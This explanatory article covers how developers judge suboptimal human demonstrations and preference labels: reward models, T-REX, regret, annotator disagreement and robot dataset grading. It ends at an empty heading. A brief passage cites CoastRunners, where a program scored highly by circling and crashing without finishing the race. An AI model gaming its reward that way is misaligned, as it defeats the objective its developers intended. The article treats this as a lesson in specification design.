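# Judging whether human demonstrations are suboptimal: annotator disagreement and label quality in preference data

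## Demonstrations, preference labels and why their quality matters

Developers train many AI systems on demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing a task. A demonstration's return is the total reward it collects under a stated objective, such as points in a video game or distance covered by a walking robot. A demonstration is suboptimal when its return is lower than the best achievable. The people performing the task, called demonstrators, fall short because they lack practice or misunderstand the task, and a system that copies them will usually copy the shortfall too. Developers therefore want to know which demonstrations are good. They mostly ask other people, called annotators (companies also call them raters, labellers or graders), but annotators make mistakes too.

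### How a system imitates a person

Suppose a person guides a robot arm by hand through wiping a table. Many times a second, a computer records the situation (camera images and joint angles) and the action (how the arm moved next). Each recorded sequence is a trajectory. A developer uses many trajectories to train a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks the robot's next action from its present situation. Behaviour cloning, the most direct training method, adjusts the network until the action it outputs for each recorded situation matches what the demonstrator did, but it doesn't measure whether the table got clean.

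For language models, the same kind of training is called supervised fine-tuning. On the discussion site Reddit, people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI researchers Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used these summaries as demonstrations of how to summarise. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle ride to the beach. He mentions that he had a girlfriend for three years but that no actual dating happened. His own summary begins, "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." The summary is usable but slightly misleading, because someone who read only that line would probably picture a man fresh out of a long relationship.

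To learn from it, a model that can already continue general text receives the post as its prompt and has to predict the summary one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, explains, this is the same next-token prediction as in the model's first training, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the calculation, so that the model learns to write responses and not questions. Training lowers the sum

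−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where x is the post and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the summary. Whatever the demonstrator wrote counts as the right answer because he wrote it.

Models inherit mistakes from demonstrations because they are trained to match them. Stiennon and colleagues note that this objective does not distinguish between a serious error, such as an invented fact, and a trivial one, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also trains the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. Suppose a fifth of the people showing a robot how to wipe a table skip the same corner. The policy that best fits the recordings will skip that corner about a fifth of the time, and more recordings from the same people will only bring the rate closer to exactly a fifth. Developers can remove some of these mistakes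 by having the system always take its most probable action, since most demonstrators did wipe the corner. Stiennon and colleagues sampled their summaries this way because it gave better results than more random sampling. But this method does not correct a bad habit that most demonstrators share.

Imitators can also end up worse than the people they imitate. A small mistake takes the robot into a situation that no demonstrator met, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to make a larger mistake. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used eight Atari games to test a form of behaviour cloning that learns from observations alone. It scored below the average demonstration in all eight.

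### Preference labels and the reward model

Developers can instead show an annotator two attempts and ask which is better. The answer is a preference label. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on his textbook, Lambert argues that judging is far easier than producing. His example is two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different language model. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, and many readers who could not write a better one can still pick a favourite.

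A label covers only the pair that the annotator saw, though, and training needs a number for any attempt the system might make. So developers train a second network, the reward model, to supply the number. For text this is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one score for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If attempt A has score r_A and attempt B has score r_B, the probability that an annotator picks A is

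P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If summary A scores 1.5 and summary B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, annotators should pick A about 62 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

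The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores, and training adjusts them to make the collected labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, a label for A has a penalty of 0.47 and moves the two scores further apart, while a label for B has a penalty of 0.97 and moves them closer together. The strength of the adjustment is one minus P, which is 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. If A really is better, one careless label for B therefore moves the scores more than one careful label for A, and this imbalance grows as the scores get further apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of any verdict between 5% and 95% however far apart the scores are.

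*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley-Terry formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, and warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth. *Robometer* (2026) also uses judgments on pairs, but its reward model for robots takes in videos of two trajectories together and predicts the annotator's choice directly. On tasks outside its training data, the model scored 0.655 on a measure of how well it ranked trajectories, compared with 0.325 using the Bradley-Terry method. The paper's explanation is that the Bradley-Terry version scores each video separately and so never compares them side by side.

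### Going beyond the demonstrator

Christiano and colleagues used preferences because people cannot demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot easily show a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human body how to do a backflip, but can recognise one. Annotators compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach the robot to backflip.

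Brown and colleagues studied the case where demonstrations exist but are bad. The established way to go beyond copying a demonstration was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. These methods typically look for a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so a poor demonstrator produces a poor system. Their method, T-REX, starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a network to assign a reward to each situation so that a higher-ranked trajectory has a larger total than a lower-ranked one, with the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the totals. A new policy then learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. If each better-ranked run of a robot is a little faster than the last, a reward for speed explains the ranking, and that reward keeps rising at speeds no demonstrator reached.

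In the hardest test with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, behaviour cloning reached 7.7 and T-REX reached 46.9. A policy trained on the true reward reached 199, so T-REX beat its demonstrators but was still far from optimal. On the Atari games, T-REX beat the best of twelve demonstrations in seven games out of eight and scored zero in the eighth, Hero.

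Most of these demonstrators were game-playing and robot-controlling programs rather than people. The researchers had stopped their training partway through, which gave demonstrations of clearly graded quality. Results were more mixed with recordings of novice human players. T-REX far outscored the best human in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but did worse than the best human in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, two maze games in which players must balance several objectives.

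A year later Stiennon and colleagues made a similar case for text. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version. Annotators then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. They preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger that had only imitated the posters 43% of the time, which puts it slightly below its demonstrators, as one would expect from imitation.

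The models trained on preferences had an advantage partly because they wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced their lead by about five percentage points, but annotators still chose the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. In a separate rating exercise, annotators gave the top mark of seven to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the human ones.

Reddit users had written the human summaries quickly for other Reddit users, without pay or instructions on what a good summary should contain. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair comparison would have spent the same amount of annotators' time on writing high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. So the result shows that training on preferences beat imitating the available demonstrations, but how it would have compared with imitating carefully written ones remains unknown.

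Language models are still trained on both demonstrations and preference labels. In Lambert's account of current practice, supervised fine-tuning comes first and mainly teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training handles style and other qualities that are hard to define. A newer stage uses reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, so those problems don't need annotators.

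### Who decides that a demonstration falls short

T-REX needs ranked demonstrations, and most of the experiments ranked them by the game's own score. Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They showed the workers pairs of Atari demonstrations with a short description of each game's goal, and asked which performance was better. Each pair received six labels. The researchers used the majority label and discarded pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure". They had the true scores, so they could check how often the workers were right. They also trained T-REX on the workers' rankings.

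| Game | Best demonstration | Crowd verdicts that matched the score | T-REX, ranked by score | T-REX, ranked by crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 88.1% | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Pong | −6 | 79.6% | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 63.0% | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 58.6% | 586.8 | 0.03 |

In Enduro, a racing game, crowd workers ranked demonstrations little better than chance, and the policy trained on their rankings barely scored. Their rankings were nearly as bad in Beam Rider, yet the policy did fine, while fairly accurate rankings in Pong went with a much worse policy. These results are the best of three training runs per game, so small differences may not mean much, but the share of wrong labels alone does not seem to determine how much damage they do. Brown and colleagues regard these workers as close to a worst case, since they had not played the games and some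 may have clicked at random. Even so, policies trained on their rankings beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

A correct judgment that a demonstration is suboptimal can also give a wrong impression of the person who wrote it. Stiennon and colleagues ran a second test on news articles, where the demonstrations were short highlights that people had written to accompany each article. Annotators preferred the article's first three sentences to these highlights. Surprised by this, the researchers checked 143 of the comparisons themselves. In 20 of them the annotators had strongly preferred the article's opening sentences, and in 13 of those 20 the highlights left out one of the article's key points. The people who wrote the highlights had often been writing for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset did not include. The highlights were suboptimal as standalone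 summaries, but many may have been good on the page they were written for.

Calling a demonstration suboptimal is therefore a human judgment that can be wrong, and it depends on an objective that the annotator may not know. With Atari, researchers could detect the crowd's errors from the game score, but summaries have no such score. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and the annotators they had trained to share those judgments still disagreed with them in about a quarter of the comparisons the researchers checked. A developer who suspects that an annotator has misjudged a summary can, at first, only compare that judgment with other people's.

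## Choosing the standard a demonstration is judged against

Comparing people's judgments helps only if they use the same standard. Two annotators who disagree about a summary may both be right if one wants it short and the other wants it complete. So a developer has to decide what a demonstration should achieve before asking anyone how far it falls short.

### Regret

The exact measure of the shortfall is regret, which is the best achievable return minus the return that the attempt earned. For a demonstration that starts in situation s,

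regret = V\*(s) − G

where G is the demonstration's return and V\*(s) is the highest return that any policy can expect from s, both under the same objective. V\* is an average over good and bad luck, so a single recording can mislead. A driver who meets only green lights may beat the average time of the best route, and one who meets only red lights may look worse than she is.

Developers can rarely compute regret, because they would have to know both the objective and the best achievable return. Even for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose objective was distance, they can only give a minimum. In the hardest test, the policy trained on the true reward ran about 186 further than the best demonstration. The demonstration's regret was at least that much, and it may have been more, since nobody has ruled out a policy that runs further. Summaries have no score, and nobody can read every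 possible summary to find the best one.

An unknown objective causes more trouble than an unknown best return. Suppose a driver takes 30 minutes to get home when another route takes 22. If the objective is to get home quickly, her drive has a regret of 8 minutes. She may not know the faster route, or she may wrongly expect a traffic jam on it. Or she may dislike motorways, and the faster route uses one. If she would accept up to ten extra minutes to avoid the motorway, the faster route is equivalent for her to a 32-minute drive without one, and her choice has no regret. If she would accept only five, it is equivalent to a 27-minute drive, and her choice has a regret of 3 minutes even by her own standard.

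A recording of a drive that doesn't use the motorway is the same whether the driver has never heard of the motorway or hates motorways, but a navigation system that learns from it should suggest the motorway in the first case and stop suggesting it in the second.

Her limited knowledge of the roads also makes it less clear what "achievable" means. She could have been home in 22 minutes with a full map, but 30 may have been the best she could do with only the roads she knew. A developer who wants a system to drive well will judge her drive against the 22-minute route, though that would be a harsh way to grade the driver.

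### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching the driver for longer cannot identify the right explanation without further assumptions. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner, which turns the goal into actions, with all its biases and mistakes. They then imagine an observer who already knows what the driver would do in every situation, so more watching would add nothing.

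Even this observer cannot recover her goal, because for any goal there is some planner that would produce her behaviour. For example, a planner that produces her actual driving whatever the goal is consistent with her wanting to get home early, late or not at all. A system designed to act on her goals can therefore go badly wrong. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever such a system does, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under at least one goal that fits her behaviour.

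Scientists often choose among rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the planner. By this measure, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She has no goal and drives this way regardless.
- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks the action that achieves it.
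- Her only goal is to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

Any explanation of a demonstrator's behaviour has to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three explanations add only a little to that program. Her regret is always zero if she has no goal or if her goal is to do whatever she does, but every action is a mistake if her goal is to avoid whatever she does. Someone who chooses between these explanations by simplicity alone could judge the same demonstration perfect or worthless.

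Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose the driver wants to get home early and is usually good at it. She would behave identically if she wanted to get home late and were usually bad at it, and the program would be barely longer.

The least secure step is the claim that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call their arguments mostly qualitative and state the result as a conjecture. They point out that a believable account of a person has to include many numbers. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to give the size of the effect for each product. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language,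 since someone could invent one in which the believable explanation is a single character. But the problem of opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the believable explanation were the shortest, its reverse would be about as short.

A later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the problem to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and a scientist can use either one to make predictions. But the choice does matter with the driver, because a system built to get her home early would take different roads from one built to get her home late.

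### What developers can use besides behaviour

Developers usually don't have to rely on behaviour alone. For example, they can set the objective themselves. If a delivery company wants short journeys, the 30-minute drive has a regret of 8 minutes by the company's standard, whatever the driver intended. Atari scores are objectives of this kind, and so are outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a robot put a can in the right bin.

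A fixed rule avoids the question of what the demonstrator wanted, but it can leave out something the developer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. By that score, a person who finished the race could look suboptimal. Checking the outcome is safer but cruder, because a can placed gently in ten seconds and a can slammed down after a minute both pass.

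To infer the driver's own goal, a developer has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which says that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In the common version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which for two options gives the Bradley-Terry formula. This works well for occasional mistakes, such as taking the slow road one evening in ten, which the developer can treat as noise. But if the driver takes the slow road every evening because she always overestimates the traffic, the developer will wrongly infer that she prefers it.

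Researchers have also modelled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, but each model covers only the errors its designers thought to include. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions about goals and planners, along with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. They call this a direction for research and do not show how few assumptions would be enough.

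The developer can also ask the driver why she took the slow road, or show her a map and see what she does next. If she keeps to the slow road after learning about the fast one, ignorance no longer explains her choice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people find out each other's goals in roughly this way. In their example, a poker player named Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that his cards are even better. Most people could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but they would be assuming that a person who wants money folds when she knows she will lose the hand. Asking Alice would help too, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes what people report about their values.

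People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Developers who use annotators rely on those assumptions, but they vary from person to person. In one study the paper cites, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choices in a decision problem were rational, and some changed their minds when a researcher argued with them.

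### Comparing two attempts

It takes less to say that one attempt is better than another. Suppose attempts A and B start from the same situation and earn returns G_A and G_B. Then

regret of B − regret of A = (V\* − G_B) − (V\* − G_A) = G_A − G_B

and the best achievable return drops out. If one driver gets home in 26 minutes and another takes 30 at the same hour, the first did better at getting home quickly, and nobody has to have discovered the 22-minute route to say so. Luck aside, the comparison also proves that the 30-minute drive was suboptimal, with a regret of at least 4 minutes. An annotator who compares attempts doesn't have to estimate the gap, only its direction, although some models of annotators assume that they compare regrets rather than returns.

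A comparison still depends on the objective. If the 26-minute route uses a motorway, the driver who hates motorways may reverse the ranking. The preferred option may also be poor, as when both summaries are bad. And if one driver set out at midnight and the other in the rush hour, their best achievable times differ, so the shorter trip may not be the one closer to its best achievable time.

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a small dataset of near-ideal comparisons of good and bad demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions, an experienced operator recorded a simulated robot arm twice, once putting a drink can in the correct bin and once picking up the can and tossing it out of the workspace. The first is obviously better, but none of the six learning methods they trained on both kinds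 succeeded much more than three times in four. A hundred good demonstrations are enough to train a nearly perfect policy, so most of these methods made poor use of the difference.

### How robot datasets set a standard

Few datasets contain such neat pairs. Mandlekar and colleagues graded the operators instead of the demonstrations in their main collection, RoboMimic. Six people used smartphones to control simulated robot arms. The two experienced operators were graded "better", the two adequate ones "okay", and the two inexperienced ones "worse". For most tasks, each person recorded 50 demonstrations, and every demonstration takes its operator's grade.

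One task was to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. The researchers trained policies on each group's demonstrations, using both plain behaviour cloning, which bases each action only on the current observation, and a version that also uses recent observations.

| Operators | Demonstrations | Length in time steps (mean ± standard deviation) | Success of plain behaviour cloning | Success with memory |
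|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 357 ± 150 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 265 ± 78 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 185 ± 46 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and better together | 200 | 271 ± 140 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

The grades are informative about groups, since the better operators were faster and their demonstrations produced better policies, but they are less reliable for single demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues treat length as a proxy for quality, and by that proxy the groups overlap. A "worse" demonstration one standard deviation shorter than its group's average takes 207 steps, while a "better" one that is one standard deviation longer takes 231. Each demonstration gets its operator's grade, even when an inexperienced operator is quick and clean or an expert fumbles. Length is also a flawed measure, because it penalizes careful operators who work slowly.

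Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to the better ones made plain behaviour cloning less successful but behaviour cloning with memory more successful. Whether a worse demonstration is worth keeping therefore depends partly on the learning method.

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot in a university café for two weeks and let visitors use it for tasks such as picking up sweets. In all, 231 people recorded 817 episodes. The researchers graded each stretch of an episode separately by hand, because visitors often switched between tasks or started playing.

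| Grade | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 3 | Smooth completion of the steps, with no more than two retries |
| 2 | No more than four retries at any one step, or a slight error such as grabbing two sweets |
| 1 | More than four retries at a step, a change to the scene such as a dropped sweet, or a method very different from the experts' |
| 0 | Free play |

One visitor used the robot to pick up a Tootsie Roll after about three attempts, then tried to unwrap it. The first half of the episode scored a 2 and the unwrapping scored a 0. Those scores are fair for the set task, but the visitor may have cared more about the unwrapping. People spent 36% of their time with the robot in free play.

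Mirchandani and colleagues also asked visitors whether the robot had done the task in the way they wanted. Those who gave low ratings tended to have lower grades, while those who gave high ratings had grades across the whole range. Visitors who gave high ratings but had low grades may have overrated themselves, or they may have wanted something the grades don't measure. We can't tell which from the ratings and grades alone.

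Some of the rules reward similarity to the experts rather than results. A visitor who picks up the sweet smoothly on the first try, but with the opposite arm from the experts, gets a 1, the same as a visitor who needed five retries. This makes sense if a system will learn from both groups and one consistent method is easier to copy. The penalty for retries is harder to defend this way. The expert recordings contained no examples of the robot letting go and grasping again, and Mirchandani and colleagues observed that some policies benefited from learning this from the visitors.

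*Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (Rana, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used a standard that ordinary viewers could apply. Nine participants guided a robot arm by hand through four tasks, including pushing a box lid shut and drawing an S on a whiteboard. Four learning methods then produced 720 robot executions. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated a video of each execution by choosing one of four levels of agreement with the statement "The robot efficiently and safely completed the goal(s) of the task". The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 3 and took the median. Workers who did not strongly agree could tick "incomplete", "inefficient" or "unsafe" as reasons.

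The workers saw the same written instructions as the participants, so both groups knew the goal. But a single rating covers completion, efficiency and safety. The question doesn't specify how to weigh speed against risk, so two workers could tick the same boxes and still give different ratings.

These ratings also apply directly to the robot's executions and only indirectly to the human demonstrations. The participants judged their own demonstrations, repeating each task until they were satisfied, and the researchers kept the last attempt. When an execution got a low rating, the cause could have been the demonstrations, the learning method or an unfamiliar starting position. On average, executions learned from the three most experienced participants scored higher than those learned from the three least experienced, and workers marked the latter as inefficient more often. With three people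 at each level, this is little evidence about the quality of any one demonstration.

Rana and colleagues also tried an automatic measure, the average squared distance between the robot's path and the demonstrated one. In the writing task, all four methods did well on this measure, but only one drew a proper S on most attempts. In the box lid task, workers cared mainly about whether the lid ended up closed, but the measure included every deviation along the way.

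### Whether a demonstration suits the learner

A demonstration can be fast, smooth and safe but still of little use to the robot that has to copy it. In *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations*, Praveena, Subramani and colleagues (2019) list qualities that developers may want and argue that the intended use determines which ones matter. A factory robot that replays one recording exactly needs an efficient motion that its joints can follow. A system that learns from many recordings may benefit from some variety among them, and some methods can also learn from failures.

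They also distinguish a plausible demonstration, whose strategy the robot can use, from a feasible one, whose exact motion it can carry out. A person who turns an object between their fingers gives an implausible demonstration for a robot with a two-finger gripper. If the person instead pinches the object and twists their wrist, the strategy is plausible, but the robot's arm may still be unable to follow the path without a collision. Developers can often repair an infeasible path by computer, but an implausible strategy is harder to fix because they have to replace it.

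In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) assume that every demonstration succeeds at its task. They define quality solely by how well a policy performs after training on the demonstrations that a scoring method selects. By this definition, a successful demonstration can still be bad, for example because the demonstrator was reacting to an object that the robot's cameras could not see. An annotator who watches only the finished task cannot notice this.

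## What annotators respond to when they compare two attempts

A preference label records which attempt an annotator picked, but not why. To train a reward model on the label, the developer has to assume something about what the annotator compared. The assumption matters most with short clips, which stop before the task is over. Some annotators will judge only what they saw, while others will think about what would happen next.

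### Three accounts of a comparison

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer road well away from it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels.) Suppose the car loses one point for every minute of driving and 100 points if it goes over the edge. An annotator sees two clips, one of each road, that start at the fork and last two minutes. Nothing goes wrong in either clip, and when they stop, the car on the cliff road is three minutes from its destination and the car on the inland road is eight minutes away.

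The most common account, which Christiano and colleagues used, is that annotators compare partial returns. A clip's partial return R is the sum of the rewards in the clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips' sums into the probability that the annotator prefers one clip to the other. Both cars drove for two minutes, so both clips score −2, and under this account the annotator would pick each road half the time.

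Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that annotators compare regrets instead. For a clip without any luck in it,

regret = V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end))

where V\* is the return that the best possible driver would earn from that point on. The best drive from the fork takes five minutes, so V\*(start) is −5. The cliff-road clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, because the car is still on course for the best possible time. The inland clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 8) = 5. An annotator who compares regrets should pick the cliff road about 99% of the time.

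Dandekar and colleagues replace the best possible driver with the driver the annotator has in mind. In their belief-based account a clip scores

R + V_b(end) − V_b(start)

where V_b is the return that the annotator expects the system to earn after training. Suppose she thinks it has a 10% chance of going over the edge in the last three minutes. She then expects 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−100) = −12.7 points after the cliff-road clip, compared with −8 after the inland one. She should pick the inland road about 99% of the time.

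Both clips start at the same fork, so the value of the start doesn't affect the comparison. The comparison depends only on each clip's return plus whatever the annotator counts after the clip ends.

| Account | What she counts after the clip | Cliff road | Inland road | Chance that she picks the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Nothing | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | The best possible driver | −5 | −10 | 99% |
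| Belief-based | A driver with a 10% risk of falling | −14.7 | −10 | 1% |

The annotator's verdict changes when her estimate of the risk passes about 5%. So two annotators who want the same thing from a car can give opposite labels if one trusts the car more.

What annotators compare affects whether their labels can identify suboptimal demonstrations. If they compare regret, they reject the clip with more regret, which is the one the developer wants to find. If they think about the learner, they may reject a flawless drive along a cliff because they don't want a clumsy system to copy it. That label helps the developer decide what to train on, but it doesn't show that the driver made a mistake.

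The accounts also treat luck differently. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return. Knox and colleagues keep luck out of regret by scoring each action on its average result, so buying the ticket counts as a mistake even when it wins.

When two attempts start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, the annotator doesn't have to imagine what would happen next. Luck aside, partial return, regret and the belief-based account then all rank the attempts the same way; *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes this for partial return and regret. Text annotators usually compare complete responses, so the choice between these accounts has mattered less for language models. It could matter more for long conversations, where a good reply may be one that helps the user later on. The experiments described below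 on the three accounts all come from simple games and simulated driving.

### Whether people judge the outcome or the decision

Knox and colleagues give an example in which partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, seems plainly wrong as an account of what people prefer. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping the same danger with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points so far, so an annotator who added up the rewards would prefer the first clip. They suspect that most readers would prefer the second.

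They then tested this with people on Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a grid of 100 squares. The van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and each move usually costs a point or two. Participants played the game before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people.

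Each account was scored by the usual penalty, −log P, averaged over these labels, where P is the probability the account gave to the choice the person made. The penalty was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. These penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither came close to predicting individual labels reliably. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that left the van better placed, so they were responding to more than the points collected on screen.

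The researchers also trained reward models on these labels. With roughly 20 to 90 training labels, the models that assumed regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those that assumed partial return. With about 180 labels or more, both kinds always did, although the regret models usually did slightly better. The partial return models reached that level only with a second batch of labels, which the researchers had collected solely to improve their results. Without that batch, they did worse than moving at random.

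Labels based on partial return can leave out information about the goal. Suppose a van loses one point for every move, so it should finish quickly. If the reward for every move is raised by two points, the van gains a point each time and should drive around forever. When the two clips in each pair have the same number of moves, this change adds the same amount to both sums, so an annotator who compares partial returns would give the same labels as before. The developer could not tell from those labels whether the van should finish or keep driving. An annotator who compares regrets would give different labels, because the change makes different moves optimal.

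Consistent labels can hide the value of a gamble in the same way. Suppose a driver can stay put for 0 points or take a bet with equal chances of winning 11 points and losing 10. An annotator who always follows partial return ranks the win first, staying put second and the loss last. She would give the same ranking if the win were worth only 9 points, even though the bet would then lose points on average. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward, but that labels based on partial return sometimes are not.

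But the regret account assumes that annotators can recognise good decisions, which requires knowing roughly what the best available choice was. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find while keeping bad driving easy to spot, and regret still fitted better. The assumption would be harder to defend in a field where the annotator knows much less than the demonstrator, such as surgery.

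### What annotators believe about the learner

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's opinion of a car changes their labels. They randomly assigned 259 people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in every pair show legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one is faster and the other leaves more room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtakes a slow driver in one clip and waits behind in the other.

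The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, one of which required strongly preferring a normal drive to one that ends in a guardrail. This left 146 people, a few of whom were randomly dropped so that each group had 46. The researchers then averaged the answers each person had given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to have the stronger preference for caution than the weaker one. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others (p = 0.229 against the crash video and 0.847 against the good driving), so the study could not establish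 that either video changed what people would have said without it.

Using only the most confident answers also limits the result. Dandekar and colleagues say that, in their experience, low confidence on such platforms often means that a person is rushing. But the videos may have changed people's confidence as well as their preferences. If so, the remaining answers from the three groups would not be fully comparable. It is also unclear how much the videos would affect a typical, less certain label.

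The crash video may have only reminded people that driving is dangerous. To test whether it changed their view of this car, the researchers asked them which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4, a language model, rate the answers for safety concerns. People who had seen the crashes expressed more concern. This supports the belief-based account, though people worried about driving in general might also list more safety skills.

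Such a belief can help or harm training, depending on whether it is right. Dandekar and colleagues studied this with simulated annotators so that they could set the beliefs exactly. A system crosses a grid of 49 squares towards a goal worth 200 points, and loses 200 points on either of two cliff squares. Some versions of the system make a share of their moves at random. The annotator assumes a share, which may differ from the true one, and labels 100 random trajectories based on that assumption. The table shows the average return after training on those labels.

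| Random moves the annotator assumes | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

A correct belief about how often the system moved at random gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, assuming a perfect system gave a better result. Larger mistakes did not always do more harm. When half the moves were random, assuming 10% was worse than assuming none. The largest losses came from underrating a perfect system, whose return fell from 7.92 to as little as 1.71. Overrating a very erratic system lowered the return by between about 1 and 3.5 points. On this evidence, telling annotators to be cautious is not a safe default.

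Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm in a simplified setting, where annotators label single actions without random error and the trained policy obeys every label. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, the loss can be no more than ten times δ. An error that doesn't change which action she ranks first costs nothing, and one about a situation the system rarely meets costs little. The proof does not cover neural networks, in which a wrong label about one situation can change behaviour in others.

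### Changing what annotators compare

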